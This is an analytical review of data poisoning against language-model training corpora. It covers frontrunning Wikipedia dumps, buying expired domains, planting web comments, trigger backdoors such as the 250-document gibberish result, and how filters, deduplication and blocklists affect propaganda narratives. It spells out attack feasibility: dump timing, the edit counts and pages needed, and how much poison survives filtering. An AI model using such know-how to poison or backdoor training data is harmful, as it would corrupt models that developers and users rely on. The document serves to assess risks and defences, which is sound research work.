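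A propaganda network gains little from expired domains because it already runs its own websites and controls them permanently. New sites also get into the archive without taking over old ones. The crawl of September and October 2022 contained 3.15 billion pages, 1.3 billion of them at addresses the crawler had never visited before. However, the network lacks the near-certainty of inclusion that split-view poisoning gives someone attacking an image list, where the address is already in the dataset.

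Common Crawl's size also makes it hard to poison a large share of it, but this protection can disappear when developers use only a selection of the crawl. The researchers calculated that one megabyte of text would make up 0.00000025% of the crawl. If the same megabyte were selected for CC-100, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, it would make up 0.0012% of the English text and 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. A campaign in a language with little text online could therefore make up a large share of the training text in that language with very little material, if the developer's filters let it through.

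### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia is a more direct way into text corpora, because developers value it and anyone can edit it. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within a few minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would probably be gone before anyone collected the page. But Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl the live site, and instead offers them complete copies, called dumps, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied. If an attacker edits an article just before the dump reaches it, the edit stays in the copy even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

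The attacker needs to predict when the dump will reach a given article. At the time of the study, Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, started a dump of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and published the starting times. Each dump took nearly a day. Several programs worked at once, each going through its own block of articles in order, at about the same speed every time. An attacker could therefore predict fairly well how long the next dump would take to reach an article from how long the last one took.

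Wikimedia did not publish the time at which its programs copied each article, but the researchers could estimate it from the edit history. A program must have copied an article after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that doesn't. Since the programs copied the articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the interval further. The researchers' estimates of past times were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and most of their predictions for the next dump were within about 30 minutes of the estimated time.

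They also needed to know how long a malicious edit would last. They considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia to find out, so they searched the editors' comments on all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for words such as "revert". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker who could time an edit to within an hour of the snapshot might therefore succeed roughly a third of the time.

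The published estimate is much lower because the researchers made stricter assumptions. For each article, they knew only the earliest and latest times at which the snapshot could have happened. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the earliest time, and required it to survive until the latest. If N is the number of articles, the average success rate is

A(a) = (1/N) × Σ Bᵢ(a) × Sᵢ(a).

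Here Bᵢ is 1 if the edit to article i comes before the earliest possible snapshot time and 0 otherwise, and Sᵢ is the probability that nobody reverts the edit before the latest possible time. The adjustment a moves all the edits earlier or later by the same amount. Editing earlier reduces the risk of missing the snapshot but gives volunteers more time to revert the edits. With the best value of a, the average was 0.065, which is the source of the claim that an attacker could modify 6.5% of Wikipedia.

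The 6.5% figure is the average chance that one timed edit succeeds, so an attacker would have to edit every article to poison 6.5% of them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports 6.17 million documents in the Wikipedia and Wikibooks part of the training data for OLMo 2, a later model in the OLMo family. Poisoning 6.5% of those would take about 6 million malicious edits in roughly a day. Carlini and colleagues expect edit rate limits and account bans to prevent anything close to this.

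A small attack is more plausible. At a success rate of 6.5%, about 3,850 timed edits would leave 250 poisoned articles in the dump, as many documents as were enough for the gibberish backdoor. Thousands of suspicious edits in a day would still attract attention, and a sentence added to an article contains much less poisoned text than one of the 1,680-token documents in that experiment. But the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again after each reversion or choose articles that few people watch. The data on reversions also cover only edits that somebody noticed and undid, and a plausible false claim could last far longer than obvious vandalism.

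The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found that 22 of those Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual training sets also often rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

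### How much of a corpus could Wikipedia poison?

Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% estimate to argue that an attacker could realistically reach the 0.1% poisoning rate of their main experiments. They put Wikipedia's share of OLMo's pretraining data at 4.3% and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole by editing Wikipedia alone. (The product of the two figures is closer to 0.28%.)

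One problem with this calculation is that Zhang and colleagues write that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, but the original estimate was for articles. An article counts as poisoned even if someone has changed only one sentence and nearly all of its tokens are still clean. To poison 6.5% of the tokens, an attacker would have to replace the whole text of every article in the estimate, the kind of edit that volunteers notice fastest.

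The 4.3% also looks far too high. *OLMo-Detect* gives 3.7 billion tokens for Wikipedia and Wikibooks in OLMo 2's pretraining data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives about 2.6 trillion for the whole of Dolma v1.7, a version of the OLMo developers' corpus. That makes the share about 0.14%, though only as an order-of-magnitude check, because the two figures come from different versions of the data. Developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia in training because they consider it good text, but they would have to include it about 30 times to reach 4.3%.

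Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer corpus from the same family, while 97% come from Common Crawl. The 0.067% is a share of documents and the 4.3% is a share of tokens, but differences in document length can't explain the gap. If both figures were true of the same corpus, Wikipedia articles would be more than 60 times as long as the average document. They average only about 600 tokens, so a typical web page would have fewer than ten.

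| Estimate of Wikipedia's share | Unit | 6.5% of that share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3%, from Zhang and colleagues | Tokens, as they use it | 0.28% |
| About 0.14%, from the division above | Tokens | 0.009% |
| 0.067%, from Graf and colleagues | Documents | 0.004% |

With the lower token share, even the unrealistic attack on every article would poison only about 0.009% of the corpus. That is above the 0.001% at which the gibberish backdoor survived post-training, but less than a tenth of the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used for belief manipulation, which they did not test at lower rates. An attacker would have to replace about 70% of Wikipedia to reach 0.1%. Wikipedia alone therefore probably can't supply enough poisoned text to match the rate that worked in their experiment if planting a belief depends on the share of tokens, but it is more than large enough if the number of documents matters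 instead.

Wikipedia made up a larger share of the training data for older models. Carlini and colleagues note that it supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a newer training set. Because Wikipedia's share of newer training sets is small, Graf and colleagues instead studied comment sections across the wider web.

### Hashes, random order and delay

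The defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. If the publisher of a list includes a hash for every image, users can discard any downloaded file whose hash doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and by the 2024 version of the paper six provided hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and the four LAION datasets. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about 75% of the requests to their domains.

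Checking hashes discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. IEEE Spectrum reported that in some datasets about half of the images would no longer match a year after the makers compiled the list. The check is therefore optional in LAION-400M. Hashes that ignore small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a malicious image that passes them.

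The paper's reviewers objected that the attack worked only on datasets without standard integrity checks. The researchers replied that no large dataset from the previous decade had these checks. Three more datasets were released without them even after the first version of the paper came out.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed two changes to the dumps. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't predict when any article would be copied. Detecting vandalism took 2.5 hours on average, so they estimate that spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each copy for a while before publishing it and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Of the edits that volunteers eventually reverted, about 50% were undone within five minutes and 90%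 within a day, so a day's delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the dump as a five-minute delay. Neither change would keep out a false claim that looks correct to human readers.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper's 2024 version mentions no change to the dumps. The 6.5% estimate applies to the 2022 procedure and would be out of date if the schedule or order has changed since then.

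These defences would not work against a campaign that publishes false articles on its own websites. A hash confirms only that a page has not changed since it was collected, and a propaganda page can be false from the start. Delaying a snapshot helps only if someone will correct the page in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with and no editor to remove malicious text. They suggest that developers could trust content only if it appears on many websites, but note that an attacker could then poison more sites. A network that already publishes the same claims on many sites would find that requirement easier to meet.

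### Evidence of use and effect

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already used split-view poisoning by searching CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found none in LAION-400M and one in CC-3M, a domain that belonged to a speculator and returned advertisements. The search did not cover text, and they had no copy of the original LAION images and manually inspected only a few thousand of the millions of domains with altered images.

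To see whether the attack would affect a model, the researchers poisoned a copy of LAION-400M on their own computers and used it to train a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They changed only images on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. In one test, they picked ten kinds of object, such as apples. For each kind, they chose one unrelated picture and substituted it for 1,000 images whose captions mentioned the object. Each set of 1,000 images is 0.00025% of the dataset. For six of the ten, the trained model classified the unrelated picture as the object. In the other test, they tried to make a filter for sexual content flag harmless pictures, and succeeded with about 90% of the pictures they tried.

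The researchers ran no equivalent test for text. They did not edit Wikipedia or train a language model on a poisoned dump. Their measurements show that an outsider could have gained access to some widely used training data very cheaply in 2022 and 2023, but the only model they poisoned was an image classifier.

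## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering?

Before developers train a model on web pages, software strips out the menus and code, and a series of filters discards most of the pages. Planted text that a crawler has captured can be lost at any of these steps. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published HalfLife, a method for estimating the chance that such text survives them all, and applied it to planted comments.

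### From comment section to corpus

HalfLife breaks the inclusion probability into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first term is the chance of placing the comment, and the last is the chance that its page passes the filters. A comment counts as captured if it remains after software converts the crawler's copy of the page to plain text. The vertical bar means "given that".

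For the first factor, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them. They estimated the other two factors from their simulated comments, using the tools that produced Dolma 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers built that corpus, starting with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Simple rules first discard pages from blocked sites, pages of unsuitable length and pages with too many symbols or repetitions. A second filter keeps only pages in English. Finally, a classifier scores the quality of each page's text, and the page must reach a threshold that depends on its topic.

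| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of pages. Multiplying all the factors gives 0.13%, but the paper's introduction gives 0.15%, with no explanation for the difference.

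Graf and colleagues' comparison of 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is about half as large, uses percentages with different denominators. The 0.13% is a share of the pages that went into the filters, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents that came out. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, an attacker who commented on every one of them would poison around 2.4% of the finished corpus. The attacker would have to post on billions of archived pages, so the 2.4% is an estimate of how much of the corpus is exposed and gives little indication of how much an attacker could actually poison.

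Whether a comment survives seems to depend mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from 5.5%. Survival also did not significantly improve when they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters. A deduplication filter, which removes repeated documents, made no difference either, probably because two different pages with the same comment are still different documents.

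### What 250 comments would amount to

To get n poisoned pages into a corpus when each page has probability p of being included, an attacker has to try n/p pages. Graf and colleagues set n to 250, the number of documents that was enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. With p = 0.0013, the attacker has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they think is feasible with automated commenting. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments.

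The attacker could well have to try more pages. The 3.4% counts all pages that show comments, including some that require an account or no longer accept new comments. In an appendix, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, have comment forms open to anyone. If only those pages are usable and they survive at the same rate, the inclusion probability falls to 0.03% and the attacker has to try about 820,000 pages. This adjustment is rough because the paper's sample sizes are inconsistent, and the appendix has about twice as many pages with comments as the main text has pages in total.

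The estimate also starts from pages already in the archive, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler comes back after the attacker has posted his comment and before a moderator deletes it. Including that chance would lower the estimate. However, the estimate should be higher for an attacker who wants to influence English speakers, because the English filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it, and he would not bother with those pages.

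A bigger problem is using 250 as the target. The comments in HalfLife average 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, whereas the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, or 3% of the 420,000 in the experiment. To match the experiment in tokens, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and would have to try about 6.5 million pages. The experiment did not establish whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters, so it is unclear which calculation is closer.

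The calculation also combines results for two kinds of poison. The 250 documents contained gibberish, but Graf and colleagues measured the survival of readable questions and answers. A page that passes the filters with a readable comment might not pass if the comment were several hundred random tokens instead.

### Advertisements and rewriting

Graf and colleagues found that planting text through automated ad networks, where anyone can buy space on other people's pages, does not work. They examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A script fills these in when a person opens the page, but Common Crawl stores the page without running its scripts.

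Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser. Most ad slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page whose text does not become part of the main page. About 6% contained text directly, but all of it was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, not text from advertisers. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which a site's owner publishes as part of the page.

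Another obstacle to poisoning is synthetic rewriting, in which developers use a language model to rephrase messy web text as cleaner prose and train on the result. To test this, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed all the filters and planted the four kinds of poison from the 2024 study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each page paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

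| Planted text | Pages | What had to survive | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | The trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | 310 | The repeated passage | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but they cannot form a backdoor if the trigger is gone. Rewriting therefore removes nearly all of the gibberish poison, the kind behind the 250-document result, but keeps about two thirds of the planted claims. This is to be expected, because a good paraphrase keeps a text's meaning and drops meaningless strings. A developer who also trained on the original pages would still be training on the gibberish. Graf and colleagues did not test backdoors explained in ordinary prose, which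 lasted best through post-training in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

### Other filters, and poison already in the archive

All these survival rates come from one set of openly published tools, and commercial laboratories may crawl different pages and filter them differently. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline in which specially trained language models score every document on several qualities, including factual accuracy. A filter like that might remove false claims that the Dolma 3 classifier lets through. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on WordPress sites they had set up on their own computers, so their estimate does not account for real sites' defences against automated posting.

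Some evidence comes from poison that people have put on the web. Website owners who object to AI training sometimes run tools that feed crawlers endless machine-generated pages, or plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three such tools and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a published pretraining corpus. These counts don't give a survival rate, because Common Crawl keeps collecting pages after each FineWeb release. But the FineWeb page shows that deliberately bad text can get from a live website into a finished corpus.

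The same study tested how well filters detect mistakes. About two thirds of the code samples from one tool contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% of the tool's samples passed a public filtering pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that such filters assess a document's format but not its correctness. An example from Graf and colleagues suggests that filters for prose have the same weakness. A page containing their test comment that gravity does not exist in Australia easily passed the quality filter.

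### Campaigns with their own websites

A propaganda network with its own websites has an easier start than someone who plants comments, because it can publish whatever it likes and its article is the main text of the page, which extraction software is designed to keep. A developer could defeat planted comments by removing comment sections, as Graf and colleagues suggest, but this would not remove the network's articles.

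If the network's English pages passed the simple rules and the quality filter as often as the pages in HalfLife did, about 14% would reach the corpus. The network would then need about 1,800 different pages to supply 250 documents. This estimate is only a guess, because the network's pages may be better or worse written than the average page with comments, and it doesn't account for blocklists and deduplication aimed at the network's articles.

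Publishers with their own sites can get a great deal of text through crawling and filtering, as state media have done. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for pages from state-owned or state-influenced news outlets. Both corpora contain Common Crawl pages that have already been filtered. The researchers found 118 million articles, including 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets, more than from any other country except the United States. They did not count how many pages the filters had removed, so the chance that a page gets in cannot be calculated from these figures. Large, established news sites may also pass more easily than a network of obscure ones.

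State media made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but much more in some smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. The share of English state-media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last part of this rise to independent outlets blocking crawlers in 2024. A publisher that wants models to train on its articles has no reason to block crawlers, so its share of the remaining news can grow even if it publishes no more than before.

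### Reposted copies

Many of those 118 million articles are repeats. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article collected in several crawls can appear several times. Removing duplicates across the whole corpus would leave 58 million articles. The Olmo 3 developers remove exact copies across their entire collection. *CuraWeb* (2026) does the same, which reduced twelve years of crawls from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Different developers can therefore end up with very different numbers of poisoned documents from the same set of propaganda articles.

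Deduplication matters most for a network that reposts one article on many sites. Exact matching catches only identical text, so a copy with a different headline counts as a new document. Other methods detect overlapping wording. The one used for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before, and drops a document if more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. This method would probably reduce a hundred lightly edited copies of an article to one or a few.

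Deduplication does not remove every copy. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the English data was too large for its deduplication method, so the developers relied on whatever deduplication the original datasets had received. Translations also share almost no wording with the original, so a network that publishes one story in thirty languages can still have thirty documents in the training data. *Olmo 3* cites earlier evidence that documents with many copies tend to be of higher quality. A developer who used the number of copies as a quality signal could therefore favour text that a network has spread widely.

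### Blocking websites and blocking claims

The simplest defence against a known network is to discard everything from its domains. Blocklists are common, but they usually cover other material, such as the spam and adult sites blocked in *CuraWeb*. The TildeOpen developers, who work for the Latvian company Tilde, also removed domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network. They describe this as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

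After this, Bergmanis and colleagues still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in their Russian data. They grouped the documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and removed the clusters about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. They reasoned that Russian law punishes people for contradicting the state on some of these subjects, so the available text is one-sided. They believe they were the first to filter a language model's training data this way.

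Removing whole subjects also discards Russian-language writing that opposes the war. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some public discussion from forums. They did not have the resources to train a second model without the filtering. They have not tested the finished model for political bias, and they say it may still occasionally produce Russian propaganda. TildeOpen therefore shows that a developer can exclude a network's sites, but it does not show how much doing so changes the model.

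A test on search results suggests that domain blocklists miss most of the relevant text. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected results from four search engines in January 2024, using queries about twenty pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 388 supported the narrative in question. The researchers then checked the pages against a blocklist they had merged from four public lists of propaganda sites.

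The blocklist caught 35% of the supporting pages, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. It caught 69% of the supporting pages in Russian, 26% in English and 4% in German. Of the 251 supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions on Russia were hurting Europe.

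These percentages may not hold for a training corpus. Search engines rank pages in their own way, and about half of the queries repeated the propaganda's wording. A list made for one network could also catch nearly all of that network's pages. Coders had to judge what counted as support for a narrative, and they agreed only moderately. Some of the narratives, such as the claim that European foreign policy has double standards, are opinions that people hold for their own reasons.

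Filters that read the text do better, but still make many mistakes. GPT-5.4, the best model Tonneau and colleagues tested, found 69% of the supporting pages when given English translations, and 27% of the pages it flagged were false alarms. In an ordinary crawl, where far fewer than 18% of pages support such a narrative, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flagged pages.

Blocking a network's domains removes the network's own pages but leaves other pages that make the same claims. If a model trained on the filtered corpus still repeated one of those claims, the network's articles could not be the direct cause.

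## Why might a false narrative need a different dose from a trigger?

Planted text that gets through the filters still has to change the model. The finding of a near-constant dose comes from experiments with backdoors. Narratives differ from triggers in ways that could change how many documents an attacker needs and whether that number grows with the corpus.

### How narratives differ from triggers

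An attacker can pick a trigger that appears nowhere in clean text, so nothing in the corpus contradicts the poison. When Souly and colleagues added clean data, none of it showed ordinary text following their trigger. A false narrative competes with any text that contradicts it. If a propaganda network claims that a government staged an attack on its own citizens, the corpus probably also contains news reports, encyclopaedia articles and court records that describe the attack differently. A larger corpus will probably contain more of these accounts.

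A backdoor also needs only one fixed response to one string, while a narrative has to change answers to questions that the campaign did not write. In the belief-manipulation experiment, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each pair of products or facts, trained on 40 of them and tested on the other 10, which still asked the model to compare the same two things. People who ask a chatbot about a war might ask more varied questions, such as who started it, whether sanctions are fair or what happened last week. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations and found that the ideological shift shrank as questions moved further in meaning from the training text, though some effect on other tasks remained.

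Finally, a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it. A false narrative has to appear in ordinary answers, so developers and researchers can find it without knowing a trigger, and developers can then train the model to answer differently.

### A simple frequency model

Suppose that a model repeats a claim in proportion to the share of relevant training texts that support it. This is a simplification, but it shows why contrary text matters. Let s be the number of supporting texts, k the number of contrary texts and p the probability that the model repeats the claim. Then

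p = s / (s + k), which gives s = pk / (1 − p).

If 10,000 texts contradict a claim, a campaign needs 0.2 × 10,000 / 0.8 = 2,500 supporting texts for the model to repeat it 20% of the time. In a corpus ten times as large, with ten times as much contrary text, the campaign needs 25,000.

| Contrary texts | Supporting texts for 20% | Supporting texts for 50% | Supporting texts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
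| 100 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

By this formula, 250 documents would give a claim a 20% probability only if no more than 1,000 texts contradicted it. Supporting texts written by other people also count towards s. If a claim already has 2,500 supporting texts against 10,000 contrary ones, a campaign would have to add nearly 2,900 to raise the claim's probability from 20% to 35%.

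The campaign would need more supporting texts than there were contrary ones to make the claim the more likely of two answers. It would need fewer if the contrary texts disagreed with each other. For example, if 10,000 contrary texts were split equally among four accounts of an event, just over 2,500 texts repeating one false account would make it the most likely answer.

When k is 0, the formula gives a probability of 100% after a single supporting text. That can't be right, since 100 documents failed to implant the gibberish backdoor. The formula leaves out the minimum number of examples a model evidently needs to learn anything. But with no contrary text, the number the formula requires doesn't grow with the corpus, which fits the near-constant dose for triggers.

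### When training texts contradict each other

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested something close to this formula on math problems. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a false one. He measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, compared with every false solution his program could have generated. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%.

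In one version of the training data, false solutions were as common as correct ones and followed a single consistent rule for each type of problem. The models gave the correct solutions 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability, depending on model size. Part of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. With solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%, which is close to what the frequency model predicts. Training gave the correct solutions no advantage over false ones that were equally consistent.

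Random errors did worse than errors that followed a consistent rule. When the false solutions contained unrelated mistakes, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability. The smaller models did not prefer the correct solutions. A propaganda network that repeats one version of events resembles the consistent rule more than the random mistakes, so neither the network nor its opponents can count on a model to treat its claims as noise.

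One exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. It left the correct solution with 55.6% in the largest model, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Consistency therefore does not guarantee that a false claim will hold its full share. The equal mixture also tests only one ratio, so it does not show that 2,500 supporting texts against 10,000 contrary ones would produce a probability of 20%. Politics also has no equivalent of a solution that a model can check by calculation.

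Contradictory text about people has a similar effect. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training existing models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university they attended. For comparison, the researchers also trained a copy of each model without the contradictory versions.

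Pham and colleagues then examined how certain each model's prediction was at successive layers, the stages of processing inside a model. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, both copies became steadily more certain until layer 40 of 48. The copy trained on consistent biographies then continued to grow more certain, while the other became less certain as probability moved to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern. Pham and colleagues suggest that models may store the two facts separately and resolve the conflict only in the last layers. If so, adding contrary text would make a planted claim less likely to appear in an answer without removing it from the model.

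The frequency model also gives every text equal weight, which is doubtful. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured formal, well-written text with fewer spelling errors when sources conflicted. A few thousand badly translated articles could therefore have less effect than the same number of professional news reports.

### When nothing contradicts a fact

Research on how models learn ordinary facts helps show how much supporting text a model needs when there is little or no disagreement. The formula does not cover this case.

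Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared how accurately models answered trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, a relevant document was one that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents.

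The researchers also ran a causal test, because rare facts might just be harder. They chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted all the relevant documents from the C4 corpus and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on what remained. Compared with a model trained on the full corpus, the new model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. It did only slightly worse on the rare ones, which the full-corpus model had mostly got wrong too.

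Few texts dispute where Dante was born, so the frequency model would predict almost perfect answers even from 10 documents. The low score shows that a model needs to see a fact repeated, as well as uncontradicted, to learn it. The document counts are approximate, because in a sample of 300, a third of the "relevant" documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained part of it. Kandpal and colleagues did not count texts that gave a different answer, so their results don't show how much contrary text a campaign can overcome.

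Repetition matters partly because models forget. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented people, places and governments. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps (adjustments to the model's parameters). They repeated some of the latter word for word and paraphrased others. After every step, they measured the probability the models gave to phrases that depended on the invented facts.

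The probability jumped after each exposure and then declined as the model trained on other text. Each doubling of the time since the last exposure removed about the same fraction of the gain. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, so the two had similar effects by the end of the measurements. A network that reposts the same article may therefore have little advantage over one that publishes varied versions, even if the copies survive deduplication.

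Chang and colleagues infer that a fact must come up often enough for the gains from each exposure to accumulate. If too much other text separates two exposures, the model loses the gain from the first before it reaches the second. They call the longest interval that still allows learning the "learnability threshold". They estimated it by extrapolating the forgetting curves and did not observe it directly.

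If there is a learnability threshold, a fixed number of poisoned documents could fail in a large enough corpus even if nothing contradicted them, because they would be further apart. The gibberish backdoor shows no sign of this. Its 250 poisoned documents were on average 48 million tokens apart in the standard corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and about a billion tokens apart in the corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model, where the backdoor still worked. Larger models may compensate by learning more from each exposure, as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did compared with the 1-billion-parameter one. Ordinary text may also interfere less with a response to a unique string than with facts about people and governments, because it never contains the string.

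Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharper threshold. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into ordinary web text and tested whether models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training tokens, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Even when the researchers trained it for 16 times as long with biographies at 20%, so that each one appeared about 3,000 times, it memorized almost none of them. Nothing in the web text contradicted the biographies.

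Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it most reduces prediction errors. Learning patterns that occur throughout web text reduces errors more than learning an invented person's birthplace, unless the birthplace comes up often enough. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained a larger model, with 410 million parameters, on 1.28 million biographies, and it remembered almost none. When they randomly discarded half the biographies and showed it the rest twice as often, it recalled 37% of the facts. By the same logic, a propaganda network that spreads its output over thousands of claims could have less effect than one that concentrates on a few.

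Gu and colleagues derive a formula for the minimum frequency, f, at which a model learns a fact:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

M is the size of the model, and α describes how quickly models improve at predicting web text as they get larger. The measurements of α predicted an exponent of 1.283, and the experiments with invented biographies gave 1.152.

The number of times a fact has to appear is this frequency multiplied by the size of the corpus. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, needs about 30% fewer appearances. This is similar to the near-constant dose for the gibberish backdoor. But if the corpus grows and the model does not, the number rises in proportion to the corpus. A model trained on 400 tokens per parameter, as many recent ones are, would need 20 times as many appearances as the same model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

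The gibberish backdoor does not follow the second part of this pattern, since 250 documents still worked when a model of the same size trained on more text. One backdoor may take up so little capacity that it doesn't have to compete for space the way hundreds of thousands of biographies do. A single narrative might also take up little capacity, but these experiments don't settle whether it would behave like the backdoor or the biographies in a heavily trained model.

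### Plausibility

Text can count against a claim without mentioning it. Few web pages deny that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but many textbooks and worked problems use the inverse square law. A more direct way to estimate how hard it will be to teach a model a false claim is to measure the probability the model assigns to that claim before the poisoning.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this for 24 false facts, which they grouped by how hard they expected each to be to implant:

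| Type of false fact | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Training data about the event |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
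| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned this description into 40,000 varied documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. This is closer to planting a narrative than most poisoning experiments are, because the documents supply background and supporting arguments as well as the claim.

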